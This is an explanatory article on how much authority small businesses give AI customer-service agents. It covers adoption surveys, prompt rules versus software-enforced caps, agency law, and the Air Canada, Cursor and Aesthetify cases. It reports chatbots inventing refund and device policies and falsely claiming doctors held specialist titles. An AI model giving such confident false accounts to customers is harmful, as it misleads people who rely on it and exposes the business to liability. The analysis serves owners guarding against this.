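# AI agents that speak publicly for small businesses: how much authority to give them

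## What these agents do and what authority means

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that answers people on behalf of a business and can take actions for it, such as booking an appointment, refunding an order or posting a reply to a review. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Big companies have run such software for some years. In 2026 a hairdresser, a plumber or a two-person web shop can switch on an agent in minutes and have it write to customers under the business's name. The owner has to decide what the agent may do without asking. That decision is partly about software and partly about the law of agency, the old body of rules on people who act in someone else's name.

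### Where the agents speak

Much of the demand for these agents comes from missed messages. Business Matters' *How UK Small Businesses Can Introduce Conversational AI on Phone Lines* (2026) attributes lost business to calls that come in while staff are busy, web enquiries that go unanswered over a long weekend, and evening booking requests that staff forget by the next day.

On the phone, the agent is an AI receptionist. *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that Zoom had opened its version to businesses on any phone provider. BT Business, an arm of the British telecoms company, followed in October with one for small firms (Moore, 2026, *BT Business wants to help UK SMBs get on board with AI*). *Call24 AI receptionist for call intake* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a typical product. It answers calls to the firm's existing number, gives the greeting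 and asks the questions that the owner wrote, records the caller's name, number, address and reason for calling, and books an appointment if the owner has connected a Google calendar.

Agents that handle website chat and text messages work in much the same way. The largest vendor of these agents is probably Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In June 2026, it opened its Business Agent to firms of every size worldwide (Meta, 2026). The agent answers questions, recommends products from a catalogue, books appointments and closes sales.

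Social media comments are a slightly different job because most need no answer. In *FridAI*, an episode of a podcast for business owners, Hamilton (2026) described a tool he built for his own shows that looks every hour for comments that deserve a reply and drafts one. He said that because it learns from his edits, he can now respond in under a minute. Vendors also sell tools that reply to reviews to the same small trades that buy phone agents. IBTimes UK's *Top AI Software for Home Service Businesses* (2026) compares tools for call handling, scheduling and reviews together, but a buying guide is not evidence that any of them work well.

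A mistake in a private call, chat or text reaches one customer, and the owner can correct it with that customer. A reply to a review or comment stays up, and strangers read it for years, including people deciding whether to buy. Public posts are therefore riskier when it comes to tone and personal details. But nobody else sees private conversations, so mistakes in them can go unnoticed. An agent could give thirty customers the wrong refund deadline before the owner happens to look.

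### How many small firms use them

The most direct official figures come from the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), based on interviews with 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Among businesses that handled digitised data, only 4% of sole traders and 4% of firms with up to nine employees used AI for customer service chatbots, compared with 21% of large firms. About 40% of those small businesses used AI for something, so most of the ones using AI let it research and draft but do not let it talk to customers.

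Canada looks similar. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of all businesses use AI and 28.2% of those have virtual agents or chatbots, or about one business in twenty overall. The American figure is higher but less certain. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) reports that 46% of small employers use AI and 29% of those use it for customer service.

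| Survey | Firms | Use AI at all | Use AI with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Sole traders | 40% | 4% |
| UK government | Up to 9 employees | 41% | 4% |
| UK government | 10 to 49 employees | 51% | 6% |
| Statistics Canada | All sizes | 19.2% | about 5% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | US employers, 1 to 499 staff | 46% | about 13% |

The American row needs care because the researchers weighted a convenience sample, the firms range up to 499 employees, and "customer service" could include staff using a chatbot to polish an email. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey, reports lower figures. Fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI in any business function, as do about 14% of retailers. Meta counts more than one million businesses using its agent, but that is a vendor's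 worldwide total and doesn't show what share of small firms use one. The British interviews ended some months before Meta's worldwide launch, so the true share is probably higher now.

### One message, from arrival to reply

Suppose a flower shop customer writes on WhatsApp that her bouquet arrived wilted and she wants a refund. A typical agent handles the message in six stages, and the owner can limit its authority at nearly all of them.

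1. The software puts a standing text, the prompt, in front of the customer's message. The owner or the vendor wrote it: be friendly, talk only about flowers, never promise a refund without asking me. The limit at this stage consists of words.

2. The software searches the shop's own material and adds the passages that look relevant, which engineers call retrieval. Meta lets the owner supply past chats, a website, a catalogue and other documents. The owner limits the agent by choosing what goes in. An old refund page will produce old answers, and past chats may contain favours that the owner once did for a regular and never meant as policy.

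3. The model writes a draft from all of this. Nothing at this stage forces the draft to agree with the prompt or with the documents.

4. If the reply calls for an action, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund order 1182, £45". An ordinary program carries it out. Here the owner can set hard limits, by leaving the refund tool unconnected, by capping the sum, or by having the program check the order first. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade such agents, has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility and then refund exactly the authorised sum. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate.

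5. A filter may check the draft before it leaves. It can be a crude rule that stops any message containing a price or a percentage, or a second model that compares the draft with the shop's policy.

6. The software sends the reply or holds it. In draft mode a person must approve each reply before it goes out. With auto-posting, the agent publishes and nobody reads the reply first. WhatsApp offers both approaches for private chats, as WABetaInfo's *Meta introduces AI Business Agent for WhatsApp worldwide* explains: the owner can type everything, can have the agent suggest replies and choose which to send, or can let the agent answer by itself. A handover, in which the agent passes the conversation to a person, also belongs here.

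### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

The prompt at the first stage and the cap at the fourth may express the same rule, such as no refunds above £20, but the cap is much stronger. The model receives the owner's instruction, the shop's documents and the customer's message as one run of text. The instruction makes a forbidden refund less likely, but a customer who keeps arguing or a contrary sentence in a document can make it more likely again. The refund program compares the amount with the cap and blocks any refund above it, regardless of what the model wrote or how the customer got it to write that.

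*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes delivery, adherence and enforcement. In its test case, a business customer has suffered a service outage, and company policy requires the agent to verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer one 30-day extension, and offer one 50% credit only if the customer turns the extension down, in that order. Delivery means that the agent has the policy, which is all an owner achieves by typing a refund policy into a settings page. Adherence means that the agent still offers the credit when the customer refuses the extension and demands cash. Enforcement means that the software blocks the cash payment if the agent tries to make it.

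*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes forbidden actions, such as granting a change to a customer who does not qualify, from skipped steps, such as not asking who the customer is. It tested an agent built on GPT 5.4, an older OpenAI model, in simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations. The agent succeeded in all four attempts on 42% of tasks. Adding a separate checker that tracked the required steps raised the figure to 62%, so the agent still failed at least once on 38% of tasks.

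*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is closer to a pure test of enforcement, because the agents had the full written policy in both conditions and only the software check differed. The check caught violations that the prompt had failed to prevent, including missing consent, missing verification and wrong refund details. Agents that encountered the check broke fewer rules and finished at least as many tasks. Each check took under a millisecond, so speed is no reason to omit it. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends permission gates for sensitive actions.

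Permissions also have limits, because some rules depend on the conversation. A program that receives only the request for a credit cannot determine whether the agent offered the extension first. The checker in *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore reads the whole dialogue before it allows an action, but it uses a language model to do so, which makes its decisions less certain than those of conventional software.

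The more serious gap is that permissions control what the agent does but have little effect on what it writes. Even if the flower shop leaves the refund tool unconnected, the agent may still tell the customer that her £45 is on its way. That sentence may be a commitment, meaning a statement that a customer could hold the business to. Only the last two stages act on the words themselves, and a filter catches only what somebody thought of in advance. Unless the agent can send only sentences the owner wrote beforehand, the only general safeguard is to have a person read the draft.

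### Actual and apparent authority

Whether the shop must honour such a sentence depends on the distinction between actual and apparent authority, which is much older than computers. Suppose a shop owner tells her Saturday assistant never to give more than 10% off, but he offers a customer 20% off a scratched lamp. His *actual authority* is what the owner has permitted, which stops at 10%. His *apparent authority* is what the owner's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe he may do. A reasonable customer would believe he could offer this discount, because the owner put him at the till, where staff usually quote prices, and 20% off a scratched lamp is not unusual. The owner will normally have to honour the price and take the matter up with the assistant afterwards. She would not have to honour an offer to sell the delivery van for £50, because no reasonable customer would believe the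 assistant had authority to make it.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the distinction to chatbots. The scripts and limits that the business sets define the chatbot's actual authority. Its apparent authority comes from the shop's name on the chat window and from the business's use of it as official customer service. A rule in the prompt, or even a cap in the refund program, therefore narrows the chatbot's actual authority but not its apparent authority, because the customer doesn't see the rule or the cap.

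Hinojosa argues that courts should not let boilerplate disclaimers narrow an agent's authority, since the customer would then bear the cost of the firm's cheaper service. That seems right for a line buried in the terms and conditions. It is less obvious for a plain statement in the chat that the assistant cannot agree to discounts, because a customer who has just read it would struggle to claim they believed otherwise.

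She argues more broadly that the business chose the tool and can supervise it, while the customer cannot check a promise when relying on it. She expects liability to push firms towards better limits and human review, in answer to the objection that it will frighten them off. This answer fits a large company better than a florist who cannot inspect the model she rents. But the florist, unlike the customer, has some control through the agent's settings, so it is still fairer for the shop to bear the loss.

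### Why the software is not an agent in law

Engineers and lawyers use the word "agent" differently. *Agentic AI Part II*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes agency in American law as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent, and nobody can sue it for exceeding its orders. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, therefore says that an inanimate object cannot be an agent and treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. The passage, quoted in McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), adds that an unforeseen malfunction does not change the user's legal position.

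This does little to protect the owner. An employer can argue that an employee acted on his own, but a tool has no will of its own. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the business that deployed the software authorised the conduct, which is essentially the same question as in agency law. Other doctrines can lead to the same result. The Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer relied on negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care that what one tells a customer is accurate.

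### What is different about a small firm

The law makes few allowances for size, but the owner of a small firm has less help with these questions and no legal department to review the agent's prompt. The UK government found that, among British businesses that use AI, 3% of sole traders and 8% of firms with up to nine employees had a formal written policy on it, compared with 56% of large firms. According to Statistics Canada, 24% of AI-using Canadian firms with one to four employees had trained their existing staff in AI, compared with 68% of those with 100 or more.

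These agents are off-the-shelf tools. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that free software and bought-in software were the most common ways for industries to adopt AI, with free software leading in retail and in hotels and catering. An owner who rents a finished product gets the limits the vendor built in. If it has no refund cap, she can write one into the prompt, but the agent may not obey it.

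A small business's losses can also reach its owner's personal finances. The Federal Reserve Banks report that 59% of small American employers with debt secured it with a personal guarantee, which lets a lender pursue the owner's assets if the business fails to pay. One mistaken refund will not lead to that, but a discount that spreads among customers over a weekend would hurt a household in a way that it would not hurt an airline.

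The agent is most useful when the shop is closed, but nobody is there then to approve a draft or take over a conversation. In draft mode, the customer with the wilted bouquet has to wait until morning, which is the delay the owner bought the agent to avoid.

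## Invented policies: Air Canada and Cursor

An unsupervised agent will eventually get a question that the business's documents either don't answer or answer in two different ways. In two well-known cases, the software told customers about a rule that did not exist. Air Canada fought a customer's claim and lost. Cursor, a young software company, admitted the error within hours.

### The bereavement fare

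Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page of the airline's website with a policy that did not allow claims after travel.

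Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. On the day of the first purchase, Moffatt had phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims, which would have corrected the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and kept writing to the airline until February 2023. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of a refund, but Moffatt did not take it. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages.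 Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, for which a customer must prove five things:

1. **The business owed the customer a duty of care.** The tribunal found one because the airline was selling a service and Moffatt was buying it. On that reasoning, almost any shop owes its customers the same duty.
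2. **The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. **The business made it negligently.** The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.
4. **The customer reasonably relied on it.** Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
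5. **The customer lost money as a result.** The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Damages for this wrong are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement. The tribunal took the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets were worth. It accepted C$380 as the fare because Air Canada, which was best placed to know its own prices, had offered no other figure. It then deducted the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway, which reduced the claim from C$880. Air Canada paid roughly what it would have paid if the policy had been real, although the tribunal never treated the chatbot's answer as a binding promise.

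Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of this argument, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. A German court in Hamm later reasoned similarly about false qualifications.

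The airline's other argument was better. It said Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, since the chatbot's answer linked to it. But the Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. This seems right, because customers who have just received a clear answer have little reason to look for a second one, and if they find one that conflicts, they cannot tell which to believe. An owner therefore cannot count on a correct policy page to make up for her agent's errors.

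### What the ruling leaves open

The tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains. The member decided the case from written submissions, without an oral hearing, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, in Canada or elsewhere, though another judge may find the reasoning persuasive.

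The evidence was also limited. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) lists the case among AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents with confidence. That may be wrong, because Moffatt used the chatbot some weeks before ChatGPT came out, and it could have been repeating a script that an employee wrote and nobody updated. The tribunal's reasoning applies in either case.

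A business is negligent only if it fails to take reasonable care, so one that had tested its agent properly might not be liable. The tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough. An owner who checks her agent's answers against her policies every month has a better argument than Air Canada had. But the tribunal also said that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, which makes it hard for her to avoid liability.

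The tribunal also did not decide whether terms and conditions could protect a business. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not supply the relevant part, so the tribunal held only that the airline had not proved this defence.

### Sam's one-device rule

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that Cursor had reached $100 million in annual revenue since its launch in 2023. In April 2025, some customers found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched machines. One of them wrote to support, and an AI agent called "Sam" replied by email with a policy that did not exist, saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

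The customer posted the story on Reddit. Other users reasonably believed the rule, because it explained what was happening to them, and several said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions.

The company corrected the error in the thread about three hours later. "Hey! We have no such policy," wrote Michael Truell, one of the founders, as quoted by eWeek. He said people were free to use Cursor on several machines and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologized for the confusion and said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. On Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, Truell wrote that the company had refunded the customer and now labelled AI replies to support emails as such.

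Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. Goldman describes a wave of them, but people who announce on a forum that they are leaving do not always leave. Cursor recovered, and a year later *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) reported its sale price. A small firm that loses thirty customers over a weekend does not have Cursor's growth to make up for the loss.

Sam did not entirely invent the rule, because Cursor did have some restriction on simultaneous use, which the company explained inconsistently. According to a reply written on the company's behalf in a thread on Cursor's own forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, users could own several machines but use Cursor on only one at a time. According to a reply in another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, using two devices at once was technically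 possible, but the system might treat it as abuse and log the user out of one. Sam's email instead described a limit on the number of devices and gave a reason for it. It is unknown whether Sam had access to posts like these, but an owner whose staff describe a rule in different ways should expect her agent to get it wrong too.

### Contesting the claim or correcting the error

Air Canada's representative admitted the error less than three months after Moffatt first applied for the refund, but the airline resisted the C$880 claim for another year. Paying at that point would have cost about as much as losing did, and would have saved staff time and avoided the publicity. The airline may have resisted because the chatbot might have given other customers the same answer. A small-business owner could reasonably have the same worry, but rejecting one customer's complaint would not change how many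 others had been misinformed. She would do better to correct the agent at once, then search its past conversations to find out how many people were affected.

An owner may also fear that an apology will count against her. The tribunal recorded the representative's admission among the facts but did not mention it in explaining why the airline was negligent. The screenshot and the policy page already showed that the answer was wrong.

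Cursor's response was much better, though Goldman still judged it "too little, too late". Cursor replied in three hours, which is quick for a company, but by Fisher's account the story was already well on its way to going viral. A florist whose agent made the same mistake at midnight would probably not reply until morning.

Cursor also looks better than it should in this comparison because its error was easy to reverse. Its agent had invented a restriction, and customers were glad to hear that it did not exist. Air Canada's chatbot had invented a benefit, so the airline had to either pay for it or disappoint someone. A shop is in the airline's position if its agent has promised a 60-day refund period that the owner never offered. The sensible response is usually to honour the promise for customers who relied on it and correct it for everyone else. For an ordinary retail refund, this will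 nearly always be cheaper than a dispute.

### Why a model fills the gap

A human assistant can usually tell when she doesn't know the refund period, but language models are worse at recognizing when they don't know something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Patterns help with spelling and grammar, but they don't help with arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. The paper makes this precise by imagining a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. When plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a model fresh from this stage will produce false statements at roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in the test, or more:

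rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A small shop's refund period is whatever its owner chose. Fourteen, 28 and 30 days are all plausible, and a model can't tell which is right from a customer's question. Its training data probably didn't include this shop's policy but did include thousands of others, so it can easily write one that looks normal. Customers believe the invented policy because it looks normal. Many software companies, for example, do limit the number of devices per subscription.

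The second stage of training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers mostly grade models as schools grade multiple-choice exams. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore averages a tenth of a point, which is more than "I don't know" scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for one author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

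Even so, invented answers are not inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, and the paper proposes changing the scoring so that models no longer lose points for admitting uncertainty. But the owner of a small shop cannot retrain the model she rents, so she can only change the system around it.

### Documents, refusals and disclaimers

The usual remedy is grounding, making the agent answer from the business's own documents. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 100 support conversations. With three ordinary set-ups, between 4.8% and 6.2% of replies contained a claim that the retrieved articles did not support. At that rate, a shop that answers forty enquiries a week would send about two such replies a week. LinkedIn's full system had strict rules to build answers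 from the retrieved articles and not from the model's general knowledge. Its rate was below 0.1%, and its answers were more complete.

That result is encouraging, but a florist probably can't expect one as good. An AI judge did the scoring, and in a separate check it agreed with human labels 87% of the time, which isn't accurate enough to measure a rate that small. The judge also checked only whether the articles supported a reply, so a faithful summary of an outdated article would pass. LinkedIn has engineers who retire old articles and test each change before release. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a current one may do better with plain grounding.

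An agent can still make errors when its answers are grounded in source documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) counts as errors answers that are correct but leave out a critical detail. These are easy to miss when testing an agent. If Air Canada's chatbot had said only that the airline offers bereavement fares, the answer would have been true, but a customer could still have missed the need to apply before travelling.

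Owners can also have the agent cite its source and refuse to answer when it has none. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax questions that must tie each claim to a passage and declines to answer when the passages it finds match the question poorly. A link alone is not enough. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer, so a person or a program also has to check that the source supports what the agent says.

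Agents refuse more reliably when the documents contain nothing relevant than when they contain something close. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared several ways of getting small models to abstain, including a written instruction to do so if the documents did not hold enough information. As the title indicates, such instructions fail when the retrieved text is misleading. For example, a forum post about using one machine at a time is misleading when the question is about owning two. The post looks like an answer, so the instruction to abstain never takes effect.

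An agent can also refuse to answer too often. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports how people used AVA, a research assistant for development policy that says when it lacks evidence. Most welcomed this in high-stakes work, but one participant said that if it kept saying "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google". A shop's customer would go to another shop, so when the agent can't answer, it should say that it will ask the owner, take the customer's details, and give a realistic time for the reply.

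Disclaimers are the easiest remedy to add, but they are also the weakest. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" does not help the customer identify the mistake, and the tribunal's view that customers need not double-check a company's website weakens it as a legal defense. A specific warning next to the answer, such as "I can't confirm refund terms, please wait for the owner's reply", is more likely to work, but an agent that can reliably give that warning at the right moment could leave out the refund terms instead. No disclaimer would have kept Cursor's customers, who could cancel without a legal claim.

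Labelling the agent as AI, which the law increasingly requires, might have made Cursor's customers doubt Sam's email sooner. It would not have helped Air Canada, since Moffatt was openly using a chatbot and the tribunal still found it reasonable to believe the answer.

The owner should therefore give the agent very little freedom over policies. It can safely send wording she has written and approved for refunds, cancellations, deadlines and limits on use. Where the software allows, it should send that wording unchanged, because a paraphrase can lose a condition. If her approved answers do not cover a question, the agent should pass it to her, even if it has found a document that seems relevant.

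This also helps with problems that nobody has written a policy for. Cursor's customers were asking about logouts that were probably caused by a bug, which no help page could have explained before the company knew about it. If Sam had passed those emails to a person, the company might have learned about the logouts before reading about them on Reddit.

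## False claims about qualifications: the Aesthetify ruling

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a beauty clinic over its chatbot's answers. A consumer association brought the case and did not have to find a customer who had lost money, whereas Jake Moffatt had to prove a financial loss to recover anything from Air Canada. The case is useful to small firms because the clinic had done several things right. Its website did not contain the false claim, it said it had hired an outside firm to build the chatbot, and it fixed the fault as soon as it heard about it.

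The clinic, Aesthetify, sells treatments such as Botox and laser therapy. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick and have their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Neither holds the German title *Facharzt*, which requires completing recognised specialist training and passing an examination.

### Three questions and three titles

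Aesthetify's chatbot answered visitors' questions and let them book appointments. On 3 April 2025, a visitor asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said yes. The visitor then asked which specialist title the two held, and it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The third question was whether they were specialists at all, and it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. It offered an appointment after each answer. All three answers were false, and the titles in the second and third don't exist in Germany.

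The changing titles suggest that the chatbot was guessing, much like the model that gave Kalai and colleagues three different wrong birthdays for the same person. The guess was a natural one, because Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left, held specialist titles in plastic surgery or dermatology. The website had never described the directors as specialists. The chatbot may have attached the other doctors' titles to the directors, the clinic's two best-known names, but the court did not investigate the cause.

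### From a warning letter to an injunction

The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. It asked the clinic to sign an undertaking by 24 April, promising not to repeat the claims and to pay a penalty if it did, and to contribute €260 towards the cost of the letter.

Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. Before restoring it, the clinic had an instruction added to the prompt to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter added to remove that word from replies. On 23 April it wrote to the association, admitting that the answers were wrong and calling them a "regrettable technical oversight", but it did not sign the undertaking or pay the €260. When the clinic also missed a second deadline of 12 May, the association sued.

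The court granted the injunction even though the chatbot had stopped making the claims a year earlier. Under German unfair competition law, one breach is enough for a court to presume a risk of another, and a business can normally remove that presumption only by signing an undertaking with a penalty.

The judgment does not give Aesthetify's reason for refusing to sign. An owner could reasonably hesitate to promise that a language model will never repeat a statement, with a penalty if it does. But refusing did not spare the clinic that risk, because the court prohibited all three descriptions and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, or up to six months' detention for the managing directors. The clinic also had to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the lawsuit.

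The €250,000 is the maximum fine for future breaches. The court did not fine Aesthetify for the answers of April 2025. Only *culpable* breaches can be fined, so a clinic that kept its filter working and tested it regularly could argue that a later breach was not its fault.

### The autonomy defence

The German Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts that could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act lists false statements about a business's qualifications as an example. Aesthetify accepted that the answers were false, so it mainly argued that they were not its acts.

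The clinic said that no human had decided what the chatbot said, because it worked autonomously, calculating probabilities within the limits set for it, and nobody directed or checked individual replies. It added that nobody could establish whether the error came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm was willing to assume that nobody had controlled the individual replies, but did not think it mattered, because a business's conduct includes what it does by technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled on a website that generated contracts from customers' entries. It held that the company behind the software was acting when the software produced a contract, even though no employee took part. Aesthetify had likewise chosen to run a chatbot and could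 give it specific instructions about how to answer, which was enough control for the answers to count as its own conduct.

The court admitted that the two kinds of software differ. The contract generator assembled passages that people had written beforehand, so a lawyer could have read nearly everything it might produce. Nobody can do that with a language model. But the court said that both programs handled each query without human help, and that the chatbot also drew on material the clinic had supplied. The second point is rather weak, because the false titles were not in that material. The better argument is overall control, which Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* identifies as the decisive factor. Aesthetify could decide which subjects the chatbot discussed, even though it could not predict every sentence.

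The ruling would probably also apply to a florist who rents an agent with hardly any settings, even though she has less control than Aesthetify had. The court based liability on having sufficient influence over the system and setting it in motion. The florist would have chosen to put the agent on her website, and she could switch it off. However, the court did not have to consider a case like hers.

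Aesthetify also tried to use the rules for businesses that give others an opportunity to break the law. An online marketplace, for example, is not automatically responsible for a seller's misleading advert, but it must take reasonable steps to prevent such adverts. The clinic argued that it had no such duty because it could not have foreseen the false answers. The court held that these rules did not apply because a chatbot is not a third party, so the clinic had broken the law itself.

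This makes the ruling stricter than the Canadian one, which depended on a lack of reasonable care. Writing in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel concludes that whoever uses a chatbot on their website bears the risk that it will hallucinate, at least in unfair competition law. An owner therefore can't avoid an injunction by showing that she was careful. Care may still help her later if the association asks the court to fine her or a customer claims damages for negligence.

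### Correct source texts and an outside builder

Aesthetify said the chatbot had learned only from the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions. These were stored in a vector database, an index that finds passages by similarity of meaning. Vendors recommend this kind of grounding to guard against invented answers, but it did not prevent the error or work as a defence. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that the clinic would be responsible even if the chatbot had contained only correct data.

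That seems right, just as Air Canada's correct policy page did not excuse its chatbot's answer. The case also shows that owners preparing documents for an agent tend to check that each statement is true, but rarely write down what is not true of the business. A sentence such as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick are doctors but do not hold a specialist title" would have given the chatbot something to retrieve. Few clinics would want that sentence on their home page, but an owner can put it in the agent's documents instead.

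The clinic also said that another company, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot on its behalf. The association said it could not know whether this was true. The court did not need to find out, because under the Unfair Competition Act a business is responsible for the people it commissions as well as for its employees. If Curia had overlooked an obvious risk, the oversight was legally Aesthetify's.

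### How the repair became evidence

The clinic also argued that nobody could have foreseen the error. It said a sensible business in its position would have had no reason to prepare for these questions before the association complained. The court had already held that foreseeability was irrelevant to a breach by the clinic itself, but it considered the argument anyway and rejected it.

The court reasoned that people considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is properly qualified, particularly after years of media reports about botched procedures. Aesthetify knew this, because it had advertised its other doctors' specialist titles. The clinic first denied advertising them and admitted it only eight days before the hearing. The court also applied a stricter standard because health was involved. A careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about its famous directors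 and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer.

Finally, the court held that the clinic could reasonably have added the new instruction and the filter before launch, since it had done so easily after the complaint. The court had already relied on this change as proof that the clinic controlled what the chatbot said, so the change counted against Aesthetify on both autonomy and foreseeability.

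This partly reflects hindsight. Blocking the word "Facharzt" is easy after receiving a letter about it, but before launch the clinic would have had to pick that word out of hundreds of possible problems. Härting points out that foreseeing every answer is virtually impossible, and that a business will often learn of a breach only from the faulty output. The court's reasoning is convincing for a question this predictable, but it would be much less convincing for a less predictable one, such as where Dr. Rick went to school.

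Leaving a faulty agent alone is unlikely to make its owner safer, because each further false answer could be a new breach, and one that she knew about. The association also had the three answers before the clinic repaired anything, so it would have had a strong case on the false statements even without the repair.

The repair was sensible but narrow. The filter is the stronger half of it, but it only checks for one word. A chatbot that cannot write "Facharzt" might still call the directors "leading surgeons" or "certified experts", which could mislead patients just as much. The filter would also stop the chatbot from correctly describing a colleague as a specialist, but this is a minor drawback because the chatbot can send patients to the clinic's staff profiles page instead.

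### Whether customers know that AI makes mistakes

Aesthetify's last defence was that the answers could not have influenced anyone. The public knows that AI makes mistakes, the clinic said, and would at least have looked at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm found no such general awareness. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they regard machines as less prone to error. It added that if customers distrusted AI answers, the clinic would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to them.

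The court cited no survey for its view of consumers, and public attitudes to AI are changing quickly. But its second point doesn't depend on surveys, because a business that offers a chatbot as a convenient source of information cannot easily argue that sensible people ignore it. Aesthetify's defence relied on a general claim about what everybody knows, not on a notice in the chat that the bot could not confirm qualifications, so the ruling does not settle whether such a notice would help.

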